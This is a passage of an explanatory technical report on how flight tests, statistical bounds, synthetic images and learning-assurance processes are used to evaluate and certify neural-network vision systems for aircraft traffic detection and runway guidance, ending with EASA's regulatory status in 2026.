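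In one recording, a second aircraft happened to cross the picture. The network recognised it only intermittently, so the tracker never reported it. The researchers suspected that the cause was the training data, which contained only head-on encounters. The pilots had not noticed the aircraft either, and the researchers found it only when they reviewed the recordings after the flight.

### How much time detection leaves

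At a closing speed of 240 knots, detection at 2.5 NM leaves

2.5 / 240 × 3,600 = 37.5 seconds

An FAA advisory circular on collision avoidance allows 12.5 seconds from the moment a pilot can see another aircraft until the pilot's own aircraft responds. This includes five seconds to realise that the two are on a collision course and four to choose which way to turn. The table subtracts the 12.5 seconds from the time available in four encounters. The closing speeds and the exact distance for the drone are examples. PilotEye can detect a drone at "a few hundred yards", according to Aerospace Testing International.

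| Encounter | Detection distance | Closing speed | Time to collision | Time left after 12.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light aircraft | 2.5 NM | 240 knots | 37.5 s | 25 s |
| Cessna 172 at PilotEye's stated range | 3.2 km | 240 knots | 26 s | 13 s |
| Two fast aircraft | 2.5 NM | 480 knots | 19 s | 6 s |
| Small drone | 300 m | 100 knots | 6 s | None |

Six seconds is enough to avoid a collision, but leaves little margin. In that time, a 30° banked turn at 240 knots moves an aircraft about 110 metres sideways. The tracker and the once-per-second output also delay what the pilot sees by a few seconds. An alert may save some of the 12.5 seconds by showing the pilot where to look, but a pilot who wants to see the target before turning still has to find it. For the drone, the alert would come too late for a considered decision.

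Drone operators have used a more cautious rule. In *Detection and Tracking of Aircraft in the Far-Field*, Dolph, Minwalla and colleagues cite a 2015 Canadian recommendation to warn the remote pilot 15 seconds plus twice the manoeuvre time before a collision. Under this rule, the manoeuvre could take up to 11 seconds if the whole 37.5 seconds were available, but less than two seconds in the 480-knot encounter.

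### Planned encounters

Chance encounters are too rare for a test campaign, so teams usually arrange for a second aircraft to fly past the one with the camera. They vary the direction, height and background, and measure the detection distance, the share of encounters detected and the number of false alerts per hour. The *A18 Final Report* (2021) from ASSURE, an alliance of universities that does drone research for the FAA, describes methods developed in seven rounds of flight tests. The methods cover level encounters and ones in which an aircraft climbs or descends into the other's path.

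Radio broadcasts can supply the ground truth. According to Future Transport-News, Daedalean pairs its video with positions from ADS-B and FLARM, a collision-warning radio common on gliders. People also mark the aircraft in the images. This manual check matters because broadcasts cover only cooperative traffic. Without it, detecting a glider with no radio would count as a false alert, even though the system is meant to find such gliders.

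Safety limits how realistic an encounter can be. Crewed aircraft normally stay separated in height, often by 500 feet. At 2.5 NM, this separation puts the target almost 2° above or below the camera's level, and at 1 NM almost 5°. The target at first moves about four pixels per second in the image, whereas one on a true collision course would not move. The higher aircraft also appears against the sky, while an aircraft at the camera's height appears near the horizon, where hills or haze may be behind it.

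Tests between drones put no pilots or passengers at risk. In *ViSafe*, a project on detecting and avoiding fast traffic, researchers flew a six-rotor drone against a slow multirotor and a faster fixed-wing drone. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) reports two runs for each configuration, which is enough to demonstrate the system but not to measure how often it fails.

### Leonardo's tests with two helicopters

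The helicopter maker Leonardo tested Daedalean's detector at its PZL-Świdnik site in Poland from July to September 2023, according to Revolution.aero's *Daedalean and Leonardo complete AI capability flight testing* (2024). The fullest account is Daedalean's own, which Future Transport-News reprinted. Engineers installed the same equipment on an SW-4 and an SW-4 Solo, with cameras in a steel housing on the nose and a computer behind the cabin. Before flying, they checked that the equipment did not interfere with the helicopters' radios. In flight, a test engineer beside the pilot watched the results on a tablet.

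| Encounter | Heights and distances | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 3,000 and 3,500 ft | Typically detected from as far as 2.5 NM |
| Crossing from left to right | About 500 ft apart, between 2,500 and 3,500 ft | Best within 2 NM, with some detections at 3 miles |
| One following the other | 1,500 to 3,000 ft apart, at 0.4–0.5, 0.7–0.8 and 1.0–1.2 NM | Continuous tracking |

One helicopter was mainly white and the other black. They swapped heights in the head-on tests, so each appeared against both the sky and the ground. Detection against the sky was never a problem. Against the ground it was usually reliable, but depended on the light, the helicopter's colour and the viewing angle. The varied colours and backgrounds make this a better test than flying one conspicuous target against a blue sky, as does the small size of a helicopter seen from the front.

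The tests with one helicopter following the other were much easier. With a height difference of 1,500 feet and a horizontal distance of 0.45 NM, the target is almost 30° above or below horizontal as seen from the camera. It is also close, and the distance changes slowly. Continuous tracking in this position is weak evidence of how well the system would track an aircraft approaching head-on.

The campaign took about 40 flight hours, including preparation. In more than 50 encounters, the system detected the other aircraft over 90% of the time, and it found most objects within 2.5 NM in two seconds. The system could therefore have missed about five aircraft, but Daedalean does not say in what conditions any misses occurred. If they all involved a dark helicopter against dark ground, the miss rate in that situation would be much higher than 10%.

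The distances are also uncertain because they came from the system under test. If it overestimated distance by 20%, a detection recorded at 2.5 NM happened at 2.1 NM, which would leave 31 seconds at 240 knots instead of 37.5. The account includes no false-alert rate, so readers cannot tell whether detecting aircraft at this range also produced many false alerts.

### Three other campaigns

The flights by James and colleagues at the Queensland University of Technology show the trade-off between detection distance and false alarms more clearly. A camera on a Cessna 172 recorded head-on encounters with another light aircraft flying at least 60 metres lower, so it appeared against the ground. In ten test encounters, requiring 31 consecutive frames gave a mean detection distance of 1,560 metres with no false alarms. Requiring only 16 frames increased the distance but produced 48 false alarms an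 hour.

At 240 knots, covering 1,560 metres takes 12.6 seconds, almost exactly the FAA's allowance. Even this result is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the 31-frame rule as the shortest that gave no false alarms on the same ten recordings, and the network had trained on other encounters between the same two aircraft. On the researchers' computer, the network processed about two frames per second, while the camera recorded 15, so it could not yet have performed this well in flight.

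In October 2018, Dolph and colleagues at NASA's Langley Research Center flew a drone carrying a camera towards a Cirrus SR22, a four-seat aeroplane, which passed 170 to 180 metres above it. They selected ten flights for analysis, five with the Cirrus and five with a small fixed-wing drone. Their software used conventional image processing, not a trained network, and ran after the flights, but the geometry applies to any camera.

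The Cirrus should have been large enough to fill one pixel at 14 kilometres, but people could first make it out in the recordings only at 2.4 to 3.4 kilometres, because haze and low contrast hid it at longer distances. At 3.4 kilometres it was three pixels wide and one high. The two aircraft were closing at 63 metres per second, which left 38 to 54 seconds before they would meet. The drone needed 30 seconds to move 300 metres out of the way, leaving 8 to 24 seconds to detect the Cirrus and plan the manoeuvre. The researchers estimated that a real-time version of their software would need 12 seconds, which would be enough on a clear day but not in the worst conditions they recorded.

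At Carnegie Mellon University, Ghosh and colleagues tested a neural network on a Cessna 182 near airports and on a drone flying towards a Bell helicopter. The drone and helicopter started at opposite ends of a runway, at different heights, and both turned before they met. The system tracked more than 95% of targets out to 700 metres. The researchers say this satisfies a standard for small drones, which also requires the distance estimate to be within 15%. At a closing speed of 100 knots, 700 metres gives about 14 seconds' warning. At 240 knots it gives less than six, so the same range would be inadequate for a light aeroplane.

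### Misses and the pilot who stops looking

A pilot who keeps a good lookout is no worse off when the detector misses an aircraft than when flying without the system. Even so, Cima and colleagues rate some misses as more severe than any failure of the landing display in its advisory role. In their table, they define a threat as another aircraft on a collision course.

| Failure | Advisory role | Autonomous role |
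|---|---|---|
| Detection lost, with warning, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Detection lost, with warning, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
| Detection lost, no warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Detection lost, no warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, with warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong output, no warning, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output, no warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

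A silent loss of landing guidance was rated only Minor in the advisory role, because the pilot would notice it. A traffic display without symbols, however, looks the same whether the sky is empty or the detector has failed. The enlarged picture can confirm that a detected object is an aircraft, but it does not appear for an aircraft that the network missed.

The advisory grades are also based on the assumption that the crew stay as alert to traffic as they would be without the system. Avidyne's *PilotEye™ A.I. Vision System* (2023) states that spotting traffic is still the pilot's responsibility. But the same sheet promotes the product as a second set of eyes that is never tired or distracted, which does little to encourage pilots to keep looking. Research on complacency suggests that some pilots will not keep looking.

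The effect of a pilot no longer looking for traffic depends on the type of aircraft to be detected. Suppose a pilot alone misses 30% of threats and the detector misses 5%. If their misses are independent, together they miss 1.5%. If the pilot stops looking, the figure rises to 5%, still far better than 30%. But for a kind of glider that the detector never detects, the chance of a miss rises from 30% to 100%. The 30% is an assumption, and for drones there is little evidence to base it on. *Seeing the Threat* (Loffi et al., 2016) describes earlier research as inconclusive on how well pilots can keep clear of drones by eye.

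### False alerts

A false alert makes the pilot search for an aircraft that does not exist, while a real one may be approaching from another direction. Because real threats are rare, false alerts can outnumber real ones even at a low rate. According to Daedalean's figures from April 2023, its system tracked more than 95% of intruders and produced less than one false alert an hour. If a pilot meets a real threat once in 50 flight hours, one false alert an hour would mean about 50 false alerts for every real one. After enough false alerts, a pilot may react slowly to a real one. The enlarged picture helps because a pilot who sees a car in it can dismiss the alert at a glance.

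Some false alerts recur because the network has learned the wrong feature. In one of Daedalean's tests, the network identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included parked helicopters whose rotors sit on a triangular mast, which Cima and colleagues note resembles a cone. A tracker cannot remove this kind of error, just as it could not when the landing system tracked a river in Florida.

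In 2021, the drone company Iris Automation published a video of encounters recorded by its own detector, Casia. Daedalean ran its system on the video, and its founder, Luuk van Dijk, reported the results in *Challenge accepted* (2021). Casia had detected the aircraft in 236 of 258 encounters. Daedalean's system detected the aircraft clearly earlier in 181 of these, by almost eight seconds on average, and it tracked something for more than ten seconds in 13 of the 22 encounters that Casia missed.

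It also produced an average of 2.5 false tracks per encounter, or more than 350 per hour of video. Van Dijk said that most were on the ground and that the finished product removes them by other means. The video was also unlike Daedalean's training data. Still, the early detections came from a version without that filtering, and the filters could delay or remove some of those detections. The figure of less than one false positive an hour is useful only alongside the detection distance at the same setting.

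Van Dijk also acknowledged that the video was an easy test. Almost every aircraft appeared above the horizon, in what seemed to be clear desert air, and most were not on a collision course. He concluded that this evidence was not enough to let either system fly a certified aircraft without a pilot.

In that role, a false alert could make the aircraft pitch down close to the ground, which is partly why Cima and colleagues grade undetected wrong output as Catastrophic. A safeguard like the one Collins Aerospace built for taxiing would be hard to adapt to traffic detection, because an aeroplane cannot stop in the air, and a monitor that could recognise a missed aircraft would have to be about as capable as the detector.

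## What test flights can prove about error rates

Suppose a landing system fails with probability p on each landing, and the landings are independent. It then completes N landings without a failure with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. If a given p makes that probability smaller than 5%, N clean landings rule out that p at 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives, unless N is very small,

p < 3/N

Airbus has not said that all thirty of its automatic landings in ATTOL were perfect. If they were, they put an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate. A system that fails on one landing in 20 would still complete thirty in a row about one time in five.

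The real ceiling is probably higher, because the thirty landings took place on only six flights, and five landings on the same runway in the same light repeat much of the same test. If each flight counts as one trial, the ceiling is 39%. Failures also raise the ceiling. Daedalean's prototype displayed guidance to the wrong object on two of twenty approaches in Florida, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 28%.

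Regulators set their targets per flight hour. Showing a failure rate below one in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flying. Showing a rate below one in a billion hours takes 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years.

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that this arithmetic assumes the system and its pattern of use don't change. Retraining a network therefore restarts the count.

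### Counting frames instead of landings

Balduzzi and colleagues allow 90 seconds for an approach, which gives 540 images at six frames per second. Thirty landings then produce 16,200 frames. If none contains a serious error, the 3/N rule gives an upper limit on the error rate of 10% per landing or 0.02% per frame, so counting frames makes the limit look 540 times lower for the same landings.

A per-frame target can also be much easier to meet. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives the example of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A network checks a series of 12 images for "No Entry" signs, and other software confirms a sign if the network detects one in enough of them. The safety assessment allows roughly one missed sign in 5,000. Suppose six detections are enough for confirmation. If misses in different images are independent, the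 network can miss the sign in 12% of images and still meet the target. Testing a few dozen images could show that the network meets this 12% limit, whereas testing the one-in-5,000 target directly would take 15,000 encounters with signs. The 12% limit doesn't apply if misses are linked, for example if dirt on a sign makes the network miss it in all 12 images.

Pai also gives a precise meaning to a network's failure rate. A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image, so its errors are systematic. Chance comes in only through the images the camera happens to deliver:

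P(failure) = Σ P(x), over all images x that the network gets wrong

A network's failure rate depends partly on the conditions in which it is used. Suppose a network fails on every wet runway and on no dry one. If 1% of the test images show wet runways, its measured failure rate is 1%. In a country where 20% of landings are on wet runways, the same network would fail on 20% of landings.

Daedalean's founder, Luuk van Dijk, sees this reproducibility as good news. He told Aviation Today (2020) that worrying about non-determinism was a red herring, and that developers need to show that their data represents the randomness of the real world, which is the harder task.

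### The bound for a million frames

A count of failures ignores how large the errors are. Balduzzi and colleagues use the sizes as well, in a bound on the normalised error, which is the network's error divided by the standard deviation it predicted. If normalised errors follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|μ − m| ≤ √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

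Here m is the average measured over n frames, and erf⁻¹ is the inverse error function, which converts the desired confidence into a number of standard errors.

The engineers wanted twelve intervals, for the mean and standard deviation of each of the six runway parameters. They set δ to 10⁻⁷/12, which leaves at most about one chance in ten million that any of the twelve is wrong. With this δ, √2 · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) is about 5.76. They did not know σ, so they assumed that it was below 5, a cautious choice given that the measured values were all below 0.75. For a million frames, the margin is

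5.76 × 5 / √1,000,000 = 0.029

The measured mean for the left-right angle was 0.024, so the true mean lies between −0.005 and 0.053. The measured variance was 0.42, and a similar calculation gives a margin of about 0.2, so the true variance could be anywhere from about 0.21 to 0.62. That corresponds to a standard deviation between 0.46 and 0.79.

| Parameter | Measured mean | Range for true mean | Measured s.d. | Range for true s.d. |
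|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 0.284 | 0.255 to 0.313 | 0.570 | 0.370 to 0.739 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 0.088 | 0.059 to 0.117 | 0.710 | 0.554 to 0.845 |
| Inclination angle | 0.073 | 0.044 to 0.102 | 0.582 | 0.375 to 0.740 |
| Left-right angle | 0.024 | −0.005 to 0.053 | 0.646 | 0.464 to 0.789 |
| Bisector angle | −0.001 | −0.030 to 0.028 | 0.506 | 0.230 to 0.678 |
| Threshold distance | −0.110 | −0.139 to −0.082 | 0.731 | 0.581 to 0.863 |

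All the values are multiples of the predicted standard deviation. If the assumptions hold, the network has little bias, and its overestimation of its uncertainty is not due to sampling chance.

Safety depends more on rare, large errors, and the table contains no direct information about those. Consider the chance that the error in the left-right angle exceeds five predicted standard deviations. The ceiling on it depends heavily on what one is prepared to assume:

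| Basis | Ceiling per frame |
|---|---|
| Only the worst mean and s.d. in the table, with no assumption about the curve's shape | 1 in 40 |
| No such error in a million independent frames | 3 in a million |
| The worst mean and s.d., with a bell curve | 3 in 10 billion |

The last figure is about 10,000 times lower than the one above it, and the entire difference comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

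### Missing frames and a missing runway

The million-frame test set was hypothetical. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed, "optimistically" by their own account, that a set of that size would give the same averages as their validation data. They had six validation sets of about 2,000 images each, or at most 12,000 images in total. With 12,000 frames, the margin for the mean grows from 0.029 to 0.26, and the standard deviation for the left-right angle could be as high as 1.5, so the network might be underestimating its errors substantially. Much of this widening comes from the cautious limit of 5 on σ, and a sharper calculation would reduce it.

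Collecting a million frames would take 46 hours with a runway in view. Daedalean's three two-hour data flights in Florida produced only about one hour of approaches, so at that rate a million frames would require about 280 flight hours. Balduzzi and colleagues estimate that 20 people would then need six weeks to label the images. This is expensive but feasible for a company seeking certification.

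The project also had no test set, because the system was still being designed, and the engineers had already used the validation images to help choose a network. If they had chosen from a fixed list of candidates, accounting for that choice would widen the margin by only about a fifth, even with 1,000 candidates. But an engineer who changes the training method in response to poor validation results is not choosing from a fixed list, and the effect of such decisions is hard to calculate.

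Leaving out a badly predicted runway is more serious. Balduzzi and colleagues disclose the omission and explain that the runway's biased errors would have skewed their later analysis of the filter. They attribute these errors to a lack of training data. But without that runway, the bound applies only to runways where the network works well, and a pilot cannot identify those runways from the operating limits.

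The million frames came from only 14 airports, where Daedalean collected its images. Even if all 14 had been new to the network and it had performed badly at only one, it could still perform badly at as many as 30% of the world's airports.

The evidence for the bell curve is good near the middle but weak at the extremes, where the large errors are. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the normalised errors departed from the curve mostly there. The raw errors partway through training were much more uneven. On a bell curve centred on zero, 95% of errors are smaller than 2.9 times the median error. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point on unseen runways, the median error was 2.9 pixels and 95% of errors were below 130 pixels, or 45 times the median. At Buochs, a Swiss airfield with other approaches in the training data, the ratio was 46.

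Raw errors can look like this even when normalised errors are well behaved, because a network may correctly predict a large uncertainty for a difficult image. But the network was overconfident about this parameter on the unseen runways.

### How many frames are really independent

Daedalean's errors persist for about three seconds, so successive frames are not independent trials. Let ρ(t) be the correlation between an error and the error t frames later. The correlation time τ and the effective number of independent frames are then

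τ = 1 + 2 Σ ρ(t), n_eff = n/τ

Balduzzi and colleagues measured τ for every parameter except the threshold distance, using the real approaches in their training set. The last column shows their results applied to a million frames.

| Parameter | Correlation time | Frames | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 3.09 s | 18.5 | 54,000 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 3.52 s | 21.1 | 47,000 |
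| Inclination angle | 3.36 s | 20.2 | 50,000 |
| Left-right angle | 3.00 s | 18.0 | 56,000 |
| Bisector angle | 2.72 s | 16.3 | 61,000 |

A million frames thus count as roughly 50,000 independent ones, and the 540 frames from a single approach count as about 30. For the left-right angle, the margin of error on the mean widens from 0.029 to 0.12. After a million frames without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in 330,000 to about one in 18,500.

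A faster camera doesn't help much. At 30 frames per second, collecting a million frames takes only nine hours, but each error still lasts about three seconds, so the effective sample size falls to about 11,000. Balduzzi and colleagues note that a faster camera would also give less diverse data.

On one validation approach at Buochs, errors in the inclination angle had a correlation time of six seconds. Such correlation times are probably too short for new approaches.

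The method also misses the most persistent errors. It subtracts the average error of each approach before measuring the correlation, so a bias that lasts for the whole approach disappears from the calculation. The left-out runway had exactly this kind of bias. Let σ_r be the spread of such biases from one runway to another, and R the number of runways in the data. The standard error of the mean is then approximately

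√(σ_r²/R + σ²τ/n)

Suppose the biases have a spread of 0.3 and the million frames come from 14 runways. The differences between runways contribute 0.08 to the standard error, and the frame-to-frame errors in the left-right angle contribute less than 0.003. Another million frames from the same runways would barely reduce the standard error. Halving it would take 56 runways.

### Gaps where flying is dangerous

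Engineers can partly check whether the test images match the conditions in service by calculating the coverage ratio. They divide the range of each operating parameter into intervals, which splits the operating space into cells, and calculate the share of cells that contain at least one image. With m continuous parameters divided into n intervals each, there are nᵐ cells, multiplied by the number of options for each discrete parameter, such as the season.

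About 70% of the 1,000 position cells in Daedalean's data contained images. Most of the empty cells were dangerous to fly. The data also had few close-range approaches pointing well away from the runway, because these are dangerous too. Such positions and headings are still within the operating limits, so a pilot who drifts into one could receive guidance from a network that nobody has tested there. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the data was not complete enough.

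The 70% figure depends on the size of the cells. With a single cell, coverage is 100%. Dividing three parameters into ten intervals each gives a thousand cells, but a pose has six parameters, which would give a million. The project's 200,000 real images could fill at most a fifth of those. A cell also counts as covered even if it contains only one picture. Some gaps are harmless, however. Daedalean had little data with the sun more than 70° above the horizon, but a higher sun makes practically no difference to the camera.

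Developers can also remove dangerous combinations from the operating limits. *LARD 2.0*, the public runway dataset, allows up to 30° of bank when the aircraft is more than 4.5 kilometres from the threshold, 15° down to 2.5 kilometres, and 10° closer in. Daedalean's limits allow 30° throughout. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) also starts with a landing system's operating limits and designs the dataset to match.

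### Synthetic runways

A simulator can place a camera in any position without endangering anyone. Daedalean made about 30,000 synthetic images from three-dimensional scenes, with full control over position, weather and light. The labels are exact because the runway's position in each scene is known.

The synthetic images were also easier for the network than real ones. Partway through training, its median error in the left-right angle was 0.1° on synthetic validation images and 0.4° on comparable real ones. A test on synthetic images alone would therefore have made the network look about four times as accurate as it was. Balduzzi and colleagues kept the synthetic images in a separate validation set and warned that results on that set do not indicate real-world performance.

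Researchers have studied this gap more closely since the first public LARD dataset appeared. *LARD* (2023) combined synthetic images from Google Earth with footage of real landings, and set the task of training a detector on the synthetic images and testing it on the real footage. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, ran a similar comparison with Airbus's own images. They trained detectors on 1,000 real daytime images from 19 US airports, on 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, or on both. They tested each detector on 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight other airports. They scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds the runways, avoids false detections and draws boxes that fit closely.

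| Training images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with domain adaptation | 67.5 | 43.8 |

Domain adaptation here means an extra penalty in training that pushes the network to represent real and synthetic runways in similar ways. It added little; the large gain came from including night images in training, even synthetic ones.

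It took ten times as many synthetic images as real ones, from ten times as many airports, to match the daytime score, so each synthetic image was less useful than a real one. The detector had also learned from ordinary photographs beforehand. The best night score was 24 points below the daytime one. The experiment can't separate the effect of darkness from the effect of synthetic images, since nobody trained a detector on real night images for comparison.

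*LARD 2.0* shows that sources of synthetic images also differ from one another. It contains about 110,000 images of runways at 260 busy airports, from three sources of satellite imagery and two flight simulators. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane simulator did well on X-Plane test images and poorly on those from the other four sources. The detector trained on all five sources did best on average. The training data did not include the test airports, but all the test images were synthetic, so the results do not show how well the best detector would work with a real camera.

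Producing exact labels also took work, because the same coordinates can mark points a few metres apart in different simulators. That is enough to misplace the label for a runway corner, so the researchers had to build a separate runway database for each source.

Synthetic images are clearly useful for training. As test evidence, they run into the same arithmetic as flights:

real failure rate = synthetic failure rate + gap

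Millions of synthetic frames can precisely estimate the first term on the right, but measuring the gap requires real images. Even if the detector by Chigot and colleagues had made no serious error on 200 real images, its real failure rate could still be as high as 1.5% under the 3/N rule.

### Flights as a check on a larger argument

Developers reply that flight tests were never meant to be the whole proof. Balduzzi and colleagues build their proof in steps. Data coverage supports the bounds on the network's errors, and a simulation feeds random errors of that size through the pose calculation and the filter. Simulating a very large number of approaches would give the performance of the complete system without further flights. Real flights then check whether the steps hold, and a single flight can show that one does not. In Florida, one wrong database entry exposed a weakness that analysis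 of the network would not have found.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* likewise treats test results as support for only some of the premises in a safety argument. Its example is a hypothetical system that uses cameras to line an aircraft up with the centreline after touchdown. The safety argument has to connect the network's accuracy, robustness and data to the hazards for the whole aircraft.

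Splitting the argument into two claims can also reduce the amount of testing. Showing directly that dangerous guidance reaches the autopilot on fewer than one approach in a million would take 3 million approaches without such a failure. The alternative is to show that the network is wrong on at most one approach in 10,000 and that a separate monitor misses at most one error in 100. This takes 30,000 approaches without a network error, plus 300 errors that the monitor catches. The saving disappears if the network and the monitor fail together.

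This is a fair reply, but a safety argument with many steps can be wrong at any of them. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in 10 million, while the other 10% have one on one flight in 100. The average risk of an accident on a new model is then about one in 1,000 per flight, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the safety argument was wrong.

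Flight tests are good at reducing that kind of risk. After 300 flights without an accident, the model is unlikely to be one that has an accident on one flight in 100, and the average risk falls to about one in 18,000. Thirty flights would reduce it only to about one in 1,300. But if the bad models have an accident on one flight in 10,000, the average risk starts at one in 100,000, and 300 accident-free flights barely change it, leaving it about 100 times higher than the risk with a good model.

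## From test evidence to certification

Test flights can check only parts of a safety argument, so regulators also want evidence of how a developer built the network. EASA and Daedalean set out a process for providing it, called learning assurance, in two joint projects that ended in March 2020 and May 2021. They drew the steps in the shape of a W, and EASA expected the process to be key to approving machine learning in safety-critical equipment. The two project reports are research rather than rules, and Cima and colleagues begin the second with a disclaimer that it should create no expectation of future approval.

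### Verifying the network twice

Conventional aircraft development follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down one side from the requirements for the whole aircraft to those for each piece of software and hardware. They build the parts at the bottom, then work up the other side, testing each level against its requirements. The W-shaped process for neural networks has a second dip because developers verify a network twice, first on the computers used to train it and then on the one that will run it in flight.

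| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Derives what the network has to achieve from what the system has to do |
| Data management | Defines the conditions of use, then collects and labels images that represent them |
| Learning process management | Chooses the error measures, the candidate networks and the rules for selecting one |
| Model training | Trains the candidates and compares them on the validation set |
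| Learning process verification | Runs the selected network on the test set and studies its failures |
| Model implementation | Converts the network for the flight computer |
| Inference model verification and integration | Tests accuracy, speed and memory use on the flight computer and connects the network to conventional software |
| Independent data and learning verification | Checks that the data met the requirements and that the team used it correctly |
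| Requirements verification | Tests the complete system |

The data requirements come from an existing standard for aeronautical databases, whose terms Balduzzi and colleagues apply to images. Accuracy means that labelling errors are small and average out to zero. They must average out because testing doesn't reveal a consistent error. If labellers always mark the runway's edge one pixel too far out, the network learns to do the same, and a test set labelled the same way shows no error. Completeness means that there are enough images, taken in the same mix of conditions as the flights in service.

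That mix is hard to describe because a list of operating limits leaves out much of what a camera records. Balduzzi and colleagues suggest also collecting a large number of unlabelled images and using software to find a compact description of them. This saves work because nobody has to mark the runways, but the resulting description is harder to interpret than a limit on visibility or glide angle.

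Developers may return to an earlier step. Daedalean's data, for example, had few images of runways wider than 50 metres. A team that finds such a gap during data management can collect more images or exclude wide runways from the operating limits. Fixing the gap is harder if the team finds it in the test results, because it cannot reuse the same test set after retraining to close the gap.

The independent check can catch mistakes of this kind and simpler ones, such as putting neighbouring frames from one approach in both the training and test sets.

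### A flight computer that engineers can inspect

Developers usually train networks on graphics processors (GPUs) with large public software packages. One of these, TensorFlow, had more than 9,500 source files in C++ alone in April 2021. Cima and colleagues note that it is hard to guarantee what so much software computes, especially on rented machines in a data centre. They are less strict about the training computers than about the one on the aircraft, provided later steps detect any errors.

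The flight computer is the harder problem. By one estimate, a detector that processes six 12-megapixel images a second can have about 100 million weights and need about 10 trillion operations per second. Ordinary processors are available with certification evidence but are too slow for this. GPUs are fast enough, but their makers treat important details of the design as trade secrets. A GPU has thousands of processing units that share memory under a complex scheduling system, so an outsider cannot easily show that even the slowest calculation will finish within the 167 milliseconds available for each image.

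The main alternative to a GPU is a chip whose logic the developer designs. This can be a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a ready-made chip that the developer configures, or a fully custom chip, which can be more efficient but costs more up front. Either gives engineers much more insight into how the chip works than a GPU does, but they have to verify the logic themselves, along with the program that translates the network into the chip's instructions. Daedalean chose an FPGA for PilotEye.

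Converting a network can change its answers. For example, storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32 shrinks 100 million weights from 400 megabytes to 100, but it also rounds them. If Δ is the largest difference between the answers of the two versions, then

error on the flight computer ≤ error on the training computer + Δ

If the conversion changes the angle between the runway's sidelines by at most 0.05°, it increases the height error by at most about 0.3 metres for an aircraft 105 metres above a 30-metre-wide runway, which is tolerable. But measuring Δ on test images does not rule out a larger difference on an unusual image. The W-shaped process therefore includes running the test set again on the flight computer.

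### Where flight tests enter

Recording flights supply images for data management at the start of the process, and flights with the finished equipment help verify the complete system at the end. The Florida flights fit neither description well, because Daedalean was flying an unfinished prototype. Such flights help find faults, but they cannot verify a product with a different computer and different software.

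Even with finished equipment, much of the testing takes place on the ground. In Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes*, the engineer German Hernandez describes a laboratory bench that reproduces the signals, cables and electrical power of an aircraft. The team creates hundreds of traffic encounters for the bench from simulated, real or altered real video. In one example, an intruder approaches at 150 knots while both aircraft are at about 8,000 feet. A bench can reproduce a true collision course, which no test pilot would fly, but the result is only as good as the video. Flying a sample of these encounters can then show whether they look the same through a real camera.

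### What carries over from DO-178C

Developers normally follow the DO-178C standard to get aircraft software approved. Most of a learned perception system is still conventional software, to which DO-178C applies unchanged. In PilotEye, this includes the tracker and the code around the neural network. Daedalean also follows existing standards for system safety and for the design of its FPGA, while Avidyne is responsible for the rest of the hardware.

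Engineers can apply parts of DO-178C to the program that runs the network. They can write requirements for it, control its versions, and measure its memory use and longest running time. But they cannot trace the network's weights to individual requirements, and learning assurance is meant to fill that gap.

Statement coverage, another familiar check, is much less informative for image networks. At level C, tests have to execute every statement, which exposes untested code. But a typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions whatever the picture shows, so a single photograph, even one without a runway, can execute practically every statement without revealing anything about accuracy.

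Some engineers hope to restore the missing link by making networks explainable. In Future Transport-News' *Explainable AI* (2022), Daedalean rejects this as a way to apply DO-178C. It proposes showing that the network performs reliably on new data and measuring the "domain gap", the difference between development data and real conditions. Explanations can still help engineers find faults. A map of the pixels that influenced an answer might show that a network relies on a hangar instead of the runway, but a sensible map for one image does not guarantee that the next answer will be correct.

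### European rules in late 2026

EASA has developed guidance on learning assurance through a series of concept papers and is now turning it into rules. The table shows the position on 10 September 2026, based mainly on accounts from that week by EASA and by Ryan (2026) in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

| Document | Date | Scope | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| First concept paper | April 2021 | Assistance to people (Level 1) | Followed by Issue 2 |
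| Concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Adds cooperation between people and AI (Level 2) | Published guidance |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General requirements for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had yet to respond |
| Concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds advanced automation (Level 3) | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| Second proposal | Planned for 2026 | Requirements for individual areas of aviation | Still to come |

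A notice of proposed amendment (NPA) is a draft that EASA publishes for comment before it changes its rules. EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 to make AI in aviation meet the requirements for trustworthy systems in the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft covers assurance, human factors and ethics in general terms. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the second proposal will link this framework to existing aviation regulations. Until then, manufacturers can see what kind of evidence EASA is likely to want, but they have no settled general route to approval for a landing camera.

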